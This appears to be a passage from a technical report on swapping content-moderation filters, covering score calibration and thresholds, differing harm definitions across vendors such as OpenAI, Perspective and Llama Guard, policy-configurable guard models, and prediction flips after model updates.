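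If only the proportion of harmful messages changes, recall and the false alarm rate at a given threshold stay the same, but the share of blocked messages that are harmless can change a lot. In the running example, where 10% of messages are harmful, 36% of the blocked ones are harmless. With 1% harmful traffic, the same filter blocks 80 harmful and 495 harmless messages out of 10,000, so 86% of the blocked ones are harmless. Moderators who review them might conclude that the filter had broken.

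Replacing a filter can change which messages are blocked if the old and new filters are calibrated for different proportions of harmful messages. Suppose the old filter was calibrated on a set in which half the messages were harmful, and the new one on traffic in which 1% were. Even if both extract the same information from each message, a message that scored 0.7 before now scores 0.023. An application that still blocks only scores above 0.7 would block only messages that the old filter scored above 0.996, which is almost none. Both vendors could still truthfully call their scores calibrated.

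### OpenAI's new scale in 2024

OpenAI changed the meaning of its scores when it replaced the model behind its moderation endpoint in September 2024. A forum post at the online-course company DeepLearning.AI, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, reproduces what appears to be the earlier documentation, which describes "raw scores" that express the model's confidence but "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

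OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, the announcement on its developer forum, calls the new scores "calibrated" because they represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. It says this will make switching easier when OpenAI launches further models, because "thresholds you set with a previous model should work very similarly". This promise applies to later changes from the new scale, but not to the move from the raw scores to the calibrated ones.

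A developer who replied to the announcement posted both models' scores for one message. The table below shows most of the categories with high scores.

| Category | Old model | New model | Above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | 0.462 | 0.893 | New only |
| harassment/threatening | 0.688 | 0.920 | New only |
| hate | 0.697 | 0.880 | New only |
| hate/threatening | 0.796 | 0.921 | Both |
| violence | 0.891 | 0.944 | Both |
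| violence/graphic | 0.464 | 0.176 | Neither |
| illicit | None | 0.945 | New only |

An application that blocks on the highest score would have blocked this message under either model, but one with a separate rule for each category would have behaved differently. The number of categories above 0.7 rose from two to seven, counting a second new category, illicit/violent, so the message might have reached a harassment team that would not have received it under the old model. Harassment and graphic violence both started at about 0.46, but harassment nearly doubled while graphic violence fell by more than half, so no single correction to the old threshold would have worked for both. This one message shows that the scores could change while the request format stayed the same, but it can't show which model was more accurate.

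OpenAI supported the upgrade with a test in 40 languages, and the new model did better than the old one in 98% of them. The chart of that test uses AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how well a model ranks harmful items above harmless ones at all thresholds. Halving every score would leave the AUPRC unchanged, so this result is evidence that the new model ranks items better, not that its scores are well calibrated.

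OpenAI's current guide is more cautious than the announcement. It describes the scores as the model's "confidence" and warns that policies based on them may need recalibration as the model changes. Both statements can be true, since calibration may make thresholds carry over better, though not exactly. An operator should plan for possible recalibration, because the guide describes the service that the application calls.

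### Does calibration make a threshold portable?

There is a sound argument behind OpenAI's promise. Let *F* be the cost of blocking a harmless message and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking is worthwhile if the expected cost of letting the message through is higher:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A threshold of 0.7 therefore suits an operator for whom wrongly blocking a message is 7/3 times as bad as letting through one that should have been blocked. The formula doesn't depend on which filter is used, so 0.7 is the right threshold for two different filters if both estimate the probability of the same event and both are calibrated on this operator's traffic.

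The formula also explains why a threshold need not be 0.5. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports that OpenAI's endpoint flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. If that score is a probability, the flag makes sense for anyone who considers a miss about twice as bad as a false alarm. An application that ignored the flag and compared the score with 0.5 would have let the image through.

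But the same threshold doesn't guarantee the same performance. The table shows three invented filters, each perfectly calibrated on 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful.

| Filter | Scores it gives | Caught above 0.7 | Caught above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.9 to 90 messages (81 harmful), about 0.02 to the rest | 81 | 81 |
| Cautious | 0.6 to 150 messages (90 harmful), about 0.01 to the rest | 0 | 90 |
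| Constant | 0.1 to every message | 0 | 0 |

All three filters have an ECE of zero. The constant filter scores every message at the base rate (the overall share of harmful messages) and catches nothing at either threshold. The cautious filter's scores contain useful information, but an operator who keeps the threshold at 0.7 gets none of it. So perfect calibration isn't enough to satisfy the contract's verdict clause, which requires a recall of at least 80%.

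Real data contain similar cases. Weng and colleagues compared their models with a constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in the training data. The constant's ECE was 0.022 on test images from the same dataset and 0.027 on a second dataset. The models' scores, averaged over the 15 wordings, had ECEs of 0.109 and 0.163, although they separated safe from unsafe inputs to some degree, which a constant can't do. Vidgen and colleagues recalibrated a second classifier, for hate speech, on tweets from the same election campaign. After recalibration, its estimated probability of hate was at most 0.4 at every score, so a rule that blocks above 0.7 would have blocked nothing.

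Two filters can also be calibrated to different events. The same message might have a 90% chance of breaking a vendor's harassment policy and a 30% chance of offending a given reader, and both numbers would be correct. This problem arises even when both scores are labeled "harassment" if the definitions of harassment differ.

Combining categories also changes the event that the score refers to. For OpenAI's filter, any-guardrail's `score` is the highest of the category probabilities. Suppose a message has a probability of 0.6 for harassment and 0.6 for violence. The probability that at least one applies is between 0.6 and 1, and it is 0.84 if the two are independent. The score is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.7 lets the message through. The score can therefore underestimate the chance that at least one category applies, even if each category's probability is perfectly calibrated.

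Improving calibration can change what an application blocks. *Temperature scaling*, a common method, takes the logarithm of a score's odds and divides it by a constant *T*, which the tester fits on labeled data. Hu reduced the ECE of the general-purpose models by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 this way without changing any verdict. The verdicts depended on a threshold of 0.5, where the logarithm of the odds is 0, and dividing by *T* cannot move a score across that point. It can move scores across other thresholds. With *T* = 2, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67, so an application that blocks above 0.7 would let through a message that it used to block. A vendor could therefore improve the calibration of the same model and change what it blocks for customers who use a threshold other than 0.5.

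### Thresholds on unfamiliar data

Weng and colleagues tested whether a threshold keeps its effect on new data. They set thresholds to flag at most 5% of safe inputs, using 8,109 training images from UnsafeBench, a dataset of safe and unsafe images. They applied these thresholds unchanged to 2,037 other UnsafeBench images and to 4,031 inputs from a second dataset, HoliSafe-Bench, which pairs images with questions. The table shows averages over the seven models.

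| Safe inputs flagged, with a target of 5% | UnsafeBench test | HoliSafe-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Three methods with uncalibrated scores | 5.4–6.0% | 16.2–17.4% |
| Two methods with calibrated scores | Not listed here | 17.4% and 19.5% |

On familiar data, the thresholds nearly kept false alarms to the target rate. On the second dataset, they produced more than three times as many false alarms as intended, even with calibration on the training data. The share of unsafe inputs can't explain the increase, since it was similar in both datasets (38% and 43%) and doesn't by itself affect the false alarm rate. The models must have given higher risk scores to the safe inputs in the second dataset.

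Calibration still improved the probabilities on the second dataset, lowering the ECE from 0.163 to 0.097 for the score averaged over 15 wordings. But improving the probabilities on average did not keep the false alarm rate stable. The experiment used general models with a safety question rather than dedicated guards, and only one outside dataset, so the increase in false alarms may be different for a text filter. The result does refute the general claim that a calibrated threshold will keep the same false alarm rate on every dataset.

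Filters also differ in how much their results depend on the threshold. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested safety filters on 21,640 human-verified samples in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. It measured F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful), at different thresholds. For two dedicated guards, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. For Gemma-3 27B, a general model given the task as an instruction, the threshold made little difference.

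An operator who replaced the general model with one of these guards and kept a threshold of 0.7 would probably miss much more harm, even though the guard might do well at 0.1. That doesn't make 0.1 a good default, because precision, and therefore F1, depends on the share of harmful items. Two of the benchmark's three parts contain about as many harmful items as safe ones. In traffic with 1% harm, a threshold that low could produce false alarms that far outnumber the harmful messages it flags.

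The benchmark also includes a "sensitive" class for items whose harmfulness people dispute. If scores reflected doubt, they would fall near the middle for these items, but all three models often scored them close to 0 or 1. An operator who sends only scores between 0.4 and 0.6 to human reviewers would therefore miss many of the cases that most need review.

Some filters rarely give scores in the middle of the scale. Na (2026, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9 would therefore have nearly the same effect. The same is true of the yes-or-no result that any-guardrail reports for Amazon's service, but this guard's score looks like a real probability. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless items, the guard kept about a tenth of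 its recall.

Na's own model, ResponseGuard, gives a score without writing out any reasoning. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. ResponseGuard and the reasoning guard were almost equally accurate on the main test of harmful answers, with F1 scores of 77.3 and 76.6. But an operator who needs very few false alarms could adjust ResponseGuard to achieve that and could not do the same with the reasoning guard, a difference that a buyer who compared only F1 scores might miss. Na tested only one reasoning guard and was promoting a competing design, so other reasoning guards may behave better.

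### Fitting a translation

Liskov and Wing's theory allows a replacement to represent values differently if a translation preserves their meaning. For scores, Vidgen and colleagues describe how to build one from the operator's own traffic:

1. Run the filter on a large number of real messages.
2. Draw equally many messages from each range of scores, so that rare high scores are well represented.
3. Have people label them without seeing the scores.
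4. Fit a curve that gives the probability of harm for each score.

Fitting the method to 50 labeled tweets from each of 20 score ranges reduced the Brier score on held-out tweets from 0.25 to 0.06. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The improvement would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, where fewer messages have high scores. More labels made the fitted curve more certain, but the gain was slowing by 1,000 labels.

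An operator can fit such a curve for each filter, old and new, so that 0.7 means the same probability on both. The curve can't fix a poor ranking, however. If a filter gives veiled threats and song lyrics the same score, they will still share a score after the curve is applied. A filter that returns only 0 and 1 will still have just two values. The results on HoliSafe-Bench suggest refitting the curve when the traffic changes.

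The curve also depends on the people who supply the labels. Vidgen and colleagues used five annotators with the same one-sentence definition of toxicity and settled disagreements by majority vote. One annotator labeled more than eight times as many tweets toxic as another, and the curves for individual annotators differed.

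## What counts as harm

A one-sentence definition of toxicity leaves annotators to settle most cases for themselves, so companies write longer ones. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted 3,014 words in the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. Most filters have their own definition, either written out or learned from labeled examples. An operator who replaces such a filter also replaces its definition, even if the category names are the same.

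### Categories and the rules behind them

A harm definition includes inclusion rules, which describe what belongs in each category, and borderline rules, which settle doubtful cases. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, has a category for financial advice that forbids recommendations tailored to one person's finances but allows general information about investing. For example, urging someone to put all their money into Dogecoin breaks the rule, but explaining what a hedge fund is doesn't.

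A rule for borderline cases can decide a large share of a category. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has a category for unqualified advice on medicine, law or finance. Its guidelines may treat such advice as safe if a disclaimer refers the user to a professional. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, leaves this category out because automated filters couldn't reliably check for the disclaimer.

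Two definitions can differ because one lacks a category that the other has, or because they divide the same material differently. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, separate sexual content about minors from other sexual content, and harassment from hate, so that customers can moderate each separately.

Differences are hardest to notice when the same category name has different definitions. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built RabakBench, a test set for the languages of Singapore, and took its list of protected traits from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines. The list includes age but not sexuality. Contempt for gay people therefore counts as an insult in RabakBench but as hate under OpenAI's definition. Contempt for old people counts as hate in RabakBench but as harassment under OpenAI's definitions, because OpenAI's list of protected traits omits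 age.

Language models also attach different rules to the same name. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) reports the policies four of them stated on "copyright infringement". OpenAI's o4-mini stated an absolute rule, while DeepSeek's model allowed exceptions, such as for educational purposes or users with permission. These were general models describing their own conduct, but a guard model built on one of them may well inherit its interpretation.

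### Three messages under four definitions

Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Google's ShieldGemma target different harms. Perspective's main score, toxicity, concerns tone. Jigsaw describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective also scores severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. OpenAI's 13 categories include both abuse between people and requests for help in breaking the law. Llama Guard 4 follows the MLCommons list, which mostly covers crimes and dangerous assistance. ShieldGemma has four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information.

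The table shows how three messages would be classified based only on the wording of these definitions. A trained model can flag things its written categories don't mention, so its actual verdicts may differ.

| Message | Perspective | OpenAI | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You play chess like an idiot" | Toxicity, insult | Harassment | No clear match | Harassment |
| "How do I shoplift?" | None | Illicit | Non-violent crimes | Perhaps dangerous content |
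| "I feel like ending it all" | None | Self-harm/intent | Doubtful | None by name |

The MLCommons category nearest to the chess insult is defamation. Abdelnasser and colleagues summarize defamation as content that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, and "like an idiot" hardly fits that definition. The shoplifting question is polite, so it contains nothing that a filter for rude comments is meant to flag, but OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example of its illicit category.

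The third message shows how much an inclusion rule can matter. OpenAI has a category for speakers who say they intend to harm themselves. The MLCommons category has nearly the same name, "Suicide & Self-Harm", but it covers responses that enable, encourage or give instructions for suicide or self-harm, so it does not cover a person expressing despair.

Suppose a forum blocks every post that Perspective scores above 0.7, then replaces Perspective with Llama Guard 4 and keeps the same rule. Going by the filters' written definitions, the forum would stop blocking ordinary insults and start blocking questions about theft. Changing the threshold would not fix this, because the new scores estimate something different.

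### What a mapping loses

To compare 13 filters on the RabakBench test set, Chua and colleagues mapped the filters' categories to the test set's six: hateful, insults, sexual, self-harm, physical violence and other misconduct. Some of these have two levels of severity. Operators who switch filters need a similar mapping and can learn from what this one loses.

| Filter's category | RabakBench category | What disappears |
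|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: hate | Insults or hateful | Whether the target was a protected group |
| Perspective: profanity | Insults | The difference between swearing and insulting someone |
| Llama Guard: defamation | Insults | The requirement that the claim be false |
| OpenAI: sexual | Sexual, both levels | The exemption for sex education |
| OpenAI: self-harm/instructions | Self-harm, level 2 | The difference between giving instructions and being in danger |
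| Llama Guard: privacy, intellectual property, elections | None | The whole category |

RabakBench's milder level of sexual content includes the sentence "Let's talk about how condoms work." OpenAI's definition excludes sex education, so if its filter lets this sentence through, the filter is consistent with that definition but misses an item that RabakBench labels unsafe. WildGuard had no categories to translate because it classifies harm only as yes or no.

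Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the mapping is imprecise. They mainly report whether a filter flagged a text under any mapped category, so the exact boundaries between categories matter less, but this can't make up for a missing category. None of Perspective's scores maps to sexual content, self-harm or misconduct, and misconduct is the most common label in the test set. Perspective's average F1 across the four languages was 28.4. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard, which received RabakBench's own categories as its instructions, averaged 81.7. Language explains part of this gap, but some of it probably reflects what Perspective was designed to detect. The comparison is unfair to Perspective as a ranking of accuracy, but it is still useful to an operator who wants to enforce RabakBench's definition of harm.

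A generous mapping between two sets of categories can also make their definitions look closer than they are. Ghosh and colleagues found that their model was 92% accurate at naming the right category on OpenAI's moderation dataset, but they accepted several answers for most of OpenAI's categories. For example, "Profanity" counted as correct for content that OpenAI labeled sexual, hateful or harassing. That may be reasonable for judging a model, but an operator who sends hateful content to one team and swearing to another couldn't rely on the 92%.

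A mapping can lose more information when the original scheme is more detailed. When Abdelnasser and colleagues mapped existing datasets to the MLCommons list, they put ten of one dataset's 14 categories into "Others". They also discarded another dataset's severity levels because their own framework had only safe and unsafe.

### Verdicts between safe and unsafe

Some definitions of harm include a middle verdict for doubtful content. Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba's Qwen team, labels content "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe". Nvidia's annotators could choose "Needs Caution" if they lacked the context to decide, and their instructions give the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!" A program that accepts only pass or fail needs a rule for converting these middle verdicts to one or the other.

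Chua and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe, while Ghosh and colleagues counted "Needs Caution" as safe in all their experiments, which produced what they call a permissive model. They point out that a gaming assistant can tolerate more dark humor than a product for business users, and they left a stricter version for later.

Of the 29,048 examples that people labeled for Nvidia's dataset, a majority of labelers rated 15,012 unsafe and 3,840 "Needs Caution". The permissive rule counts only the first group as unsafe, which is 52% of the examples, while the strict rule counts both, which is 65%. Two filters trained on the same labels could therefore differ quite a lot in what they flag as harmful.

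Alibaba tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard under both readings in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on another of the company's filters. The table shows F1 scores for users' prompts.

| Benchmark | "Controversial" counts as safe | "Controversial" counts as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (Nvidia's earlier dataset) | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| ToxicChat | 81.3 | 63.7 |
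| RTP-LX (multilingual toxicity) | 48.9 | 84.8 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 78.1 | 77.7 |

The two readings differ by up to 36 points on single benchmarks, although their averages are almost the same. An operator who looked only at the averages would miss how much the middle verdict matters. (The ten benchmarks include the first three in the table but not RTP-LX.) The filter's underlying judgments are identical in both columns, so the differences come entirely from where the benchmark's creators and the tester drew the line. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) likewise finds that safety policies are inconsistent across benchmarks and guard models, and that the strict reading suits Aegis better.

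A wrapper that reduces three verdicts to a true-or-false field such as `valid` already determines whether doubtful content counts as harmful. An operator's contract should therefore specify what happens to doubtful content, and the operator should check how the wrapper classifies it.

### Seven systems, the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) made what they call the first large-scale comparison of how moderation systems treat identical content. They tested OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation endpoints, Perspective, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3.

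Each hateful sentence begins with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups and adds one of 55 hateful phrases, such as "are criminals". Many continue with one of 70 endings, which range from weak incitement to specific calls for violence. The groups include religions, races, occupations, political camps and people with particular interests, and some are named with slurs. These combinations produced 958,500 hateful sentences, or 7,668 for each group. Positive and neutral sentences, added as controls, brought the total to over 1.3 million.

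The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. The systems agreed most on sentences about sexual orientation, race and gender, and least on those about education and interest groups. The table gives the averages for two groups.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
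|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 |

An application that blocks above 0.7 would behave very differently with the system at the top of the first column than with the one at the bottom. But these averages can't show how far the systems disagree about what hate speech is, because the numbers mean different things. Two systems could agree about every sentence and still have very different averages. The endpoints return a confidence. The general models rated the severity of each sentence from 1 to 10, where 5 stood for "moderate hate speech". Perspective scores toxicity, which Fasching and Lelkes read as hate speech.

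Comparing the two groups within a row helps a little, because each row uses one scale. OpenAI's average score for the sentences about Christians is nearly double its average for those about "woke people", which fits its written definition, under which religion is a protected trait but political opinion isn't. But every system in the table scored the sentences about Christians higher, so the systems might agree on the order and differ only in how steeply their scores rise.

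Fasching and Lelkes also collected yes-or-no verdicts from every system except Perspective, which gives none. For each group, they estimated the score at which a system's verdict changes. Mistral's endpoint flagged sentences scoring above 0.629 and OpenAI's flagged those above roughly 0.40, for every group. OpenAI's lower cutoff offsets some of the difference in scores, so the two endpoints probably disagree less in their verdicts on hateful sentences than in their average scores.

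On some of the positive sentences, however, different scales can't explain the disagreement. These praise a group, as in "All [group] are great people." For members of the Ku Klux Klan, OpenAI's average was 0.03 and Mistral's was above 0.99. The cutoffs put a limit on how often the verdicts could have matched:

1. If a share *q* of the sentences scored at least 0.40 on OpenAI's endpoint, the average would be at least 0.40 × *q*. With an average of 0.03, *q* is at most 7.5%.
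2. On Mistral's endpoint, a sentence that escapes a flag falls short of 1 by at least 0.371. With an average above 0.99, at most 0.01 / 0.371, or 2.7%, can have escaped.
3. Mistral's endpoint therefore flagged at least 97.3% of the sentences and OpenAI's at most 7.5%, so their verdicts differed on about 90% or more.

This is a disagreement about a borderline rule, whether praise for a hateful group is itself hateful. A similar disagreement arises over slurs. For positive sentences that used slurs for Black people, Claude's averages were between 0.855 and 0.998, and the OpenAI endpoint's were between 0.018 and 0.142. A forum could reasonably want either rule.

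The score at which the general models flagged text also varied with the group it targeted. Claude and GPT-4o flagged nearly everything that contained the strongest slurs, whatever score they gave it, while Mistral Large's cutoff ranged from about 0.4 for Christians to above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. An application that uses such a model's verdict enforces different rules from one that uses its score.

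The study has no human labels, so it measures how often the systems disagree but not which one is right. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, a summary from the researchers' own school, mentions a follow-up that compares the systems with people's judgments. The test sentences are artificial and all in English, and some, such as those praising the Klan, would be rare on most forums. The systems could therefore disagree much less often on ordinary posts. The general models have also had several successors since the study.

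Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see the models' own. A definition would probably not have removed the disagreement. In a preliminary test on 1,000 sentences, they tried ten prompts that differed in detail and in how they defined hate speech. Each model stayed highly consistent across the prompts (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.9), but the models still disagreed substantially with each other.

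### Letting the operator write the definition

Newer filters let the operator define harm. gpt-oss-safeguard, YuFeng-XGuard and DynaGuard, which *LPG* (2026) describes as a framework for user-defined safety policies, all take a written policy as input along with the message. An operator who changes filters can give the new one the same policy. A children's forum can state in its policy that all swearing is banned, and nobody has to map profanity to harassment.

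This is a good answer to missing categories and mismatched names. It also fits the theory of substitution, since the operator's contract already refers to the operator's own definition of harm. However, two filters may still apply the same text differently.

One reason for doubt is that filters use the text differently. YuFeng-XGuard's instructions contain only the names of its 28 built-in categories, and the model learned the standards for them in training. An operator can add a category or widen or narrow an existing one, but only those changes are written down. If the operator moves to another filter, the built-in standards do not transfer. *SafePyramid* (2026) finds that gpt-oss-safeguard, DynaGuard and similar filters treat user-provided policies in "substantially different ways" and differ even in the output they should produce. A claim to be configurable may also be untested. According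 to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), LlavaGuard's developers advertised the image filter as configurable but trained and evaluated it under a single policy.

Researchers can test whether a filter follows a policy by changing the policy so that the right answer flips. *LPG* deletes every rule that an unsafe example breaks, which makes the example safe. *SingGuard* (2026) also tests the reverse, where the policy bans something normally safe. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model, was right on 94% of the examples that were safe by default and stayed safe. Its accuracy was 74% when the policy allowed something normally unsafe and 38% when the policy banned something normally safe. The SingGuard model, trained to follow changing policies, reached 57% on the new bans in its most careful mode. These models thus make the most errors on an operator's unusual prohibitions, which are the best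 reason to write a policy.

In each of two tests, Alibaba gave several models the same rules. One test added new bans for an online shop, and the other widened or narrowed existing categories.

| Model | New bans: recall | New bans: precision | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
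| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |

A shop that switched from gpt-oss-safeguard to YuFeng-XGuard and kept the same rules would catch 84 of every 100 forbidden listings instead of 64. Alibaba designed both tests and trained YuFeng-XGuard on policies of this kind, so the results may overstate its model's performance. The general Qwen models had no such training, and they also differ widely from each other.

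The most realistic evidence comes from Majumdar and colleagues, who gave several models the same written policy for Bluesky and had them judge 4,000 real posts. The policy had 177 rules, with definitions, reasons and exceptions. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, mostly chose the same label. Their agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. It was higher on the other kinds of post. This is much more agreement than the hate-speech averages might suggest. The two researchers who labeled the posts also disagreed on some of them, scoring 0.81 on a different measure, Cohen's kappa.

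The remaining disagreements followed a pattern. Gemma often labeled posts rude that Qwen labeled safe. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for the rules behind these verdicts, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. Both models had both passages but weighted them differently. Qwen also labeled some posts as porn that Gemma put under milder sexual categories. This matters if an application hides porn but only adds a warning to milder sexual content.

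The models also still differed in strictness. Among 1,000 random posts, of which people judged 27 harmful, the published precision and recall imply that Google's Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 about 51. An operator who switched from Gemini 3.5 to GPT-5.6 would have about 50% more flagged posts to deal with, even with the same policy wording.

Adding specific rules to the bare category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to the human labels. But Llama Guard, the only dedicated safety model in the test, had an F1 of just 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and the full policy didn't close the gap. Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that training with detailed category descriptions gave no consistent advantage over training with a list of category names. They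 suspect that the underlying model had already learned what the names meant. If so, it may partly be applying those learned definitions whatever the operator writes.

Operators without a detailed policy can supply past moderation decisions instead. In the Bluesky test, Gemini did about as well on random posts with such examples (F1 of 0.59) as with the written rules (0.60), although the examples roughly tripled its cost and running time. Operators can reuse the examples with a new filter, just as they can reuse a written policy. The posts most worth including are those like the ones Gemma and Qwen disagreed on when deciding between rude and safe.

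## Which errors a filter makes and how it fails

Two filters that apply the same written policy can fail on different messages. A filter may give a wrong answer, such as a low score for a threat, or no usable answer, for instance because its server is down. An operator can learn little about either kind of failure from a single accuracy figure.

### Equal recall, different misses

Suppose the old filter and the new one each catch 950 of 1,000 harmful messages. Both have a recall of 95%, but they may miss different messages.

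| | If the misses coincide | If they don't overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both filters catch | 950 | 900 |
| Only the old filter catches | 0 | 50 |
| Only the new filter catches | 0 | 50 |
| Both filters miss | 50 | 0 |

In the last column, 50 harmful messages that the operator used to block now get through. The new filter also catches 50 that the old one missed, so the total number missed is the same, but the operator may still be worse off. Moderators learn over time what a filter misses and make up for it, perhaps by banning certain words or reading certain threads themselves, and they have not yet done this for the new filter.

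A *negative flip* is an item that the old filter judged correctly and the new one judges wrongly. A *positive flip* is the reverse. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two:

accuracy(new) − accuracy(old) = (positive flips − negative flips) / all items

Accuracy can therefore stay the same with no flips or with many. But every negative flip is an error by the new filter, so if that filter is wrong about 2% of messages, at most 2% of messages can be negative flips.

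*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) uses the term "predictive multiplicity" for tasks on which competing models give conflicting predictions. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) found such conflicts among language models trained to detect toxic text that differed only in their random seed, a number that affects a model's starting values. For about 30% of the texts, the verdict could change with the seed. Two given copies would usually disagree on fewer texts, because the 30% covers differences among all the copies. Some copies disagreed even about texts on which the human annotators were unanimous. The models were older and smaller than today's guard models, so the figure may not carry over, but a vendor who retrains a filter on the same data should still expect some verdicts to change.

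### Flips after an update

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted negative flips when one version of a general language model replaced another. The table shows some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Formerly right answers now wrong |
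|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 24.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 4.9% |

In the first row, of the 1,245 questions that its predecessor had answered correctly, Qwen 3 got 365 wrong. Its accuracy on the 3,000 questions still rose, so it must have correctly answered about 430 that its predecessor had missed. The accuracy gain does not predict the number of flips well, and the difficulty of the task seems to matter more. Qwen 2.5 answered only about 42% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, some of them probably by luck, but about 91% of the GSM8K problems. A filter update might likewise cause few flips on plain insults and many on borderline remarks, though these models were answering exam questions, not moderating content.

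Updated image classifiers also get some images wrong that the earlier version got right. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn additional categories. In one comparison on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, yet 6.1% of the images in those categories flipped from right to wrong. They explain that adding categories shrinks the right category's lead over the runner-up, so a slight shift can overturn even a confident answer.

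Filter vendors also add categories, as OpenAI did in 2024. The crowding may be weaker there, because a message can belong to several harm categories at once, whereas each photograph in these tests had one right answer. Ricci and colleagues also developed a training method that protects the old categories' lead and trains the new model to imitate the old one where it was right. In another ImageNet comparison, the method reduced negative flips from 9.2% of images to about 6%. A vendor could try this when updating its own filter. It is of little use to an operator switching vendors, because the new filter's developer would need the old model during training.

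Nobody has found a reliable way to predict which items will flip. Sheng and Lu tested several signals, including the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's, and none was best in every case. Among MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, ranking questions by the new model's confidence rated a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time, where 50% is chance. An operator without labels can't identify those questions, and among all questions the figure was 59% to 63%. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model, which clearly raised accuracy in only one of three cases and is impossible once the old service has closed.

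Predicting errors in general looks more promising. *CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a separate model to judge whether a filter's verdict is right. On unfamiliar data, versions that learned from examples in their prompts were on average 15.8 points more accurate than assuming every verdict is right. The gain was 25.8 points for a weak filter, IBM's Granite Guardian, but 13.6 for a stronger one, so the method helps less as filters improve. An operator could use such a model to choose which of a new filter's verdicts people should check.

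### Where the errors fall

Errors also cluster in certain kinds of content. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries sent in 2024. The table shows results for two of its four datasets. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that express hate indirectly, without slurs. Civil Comments contains longer comments written by people, with more open hate.

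| Service | ToxiGen: false alarms | ToxiGen: missed hate | Civil Comments: false alarms | Civil Comments: missed hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
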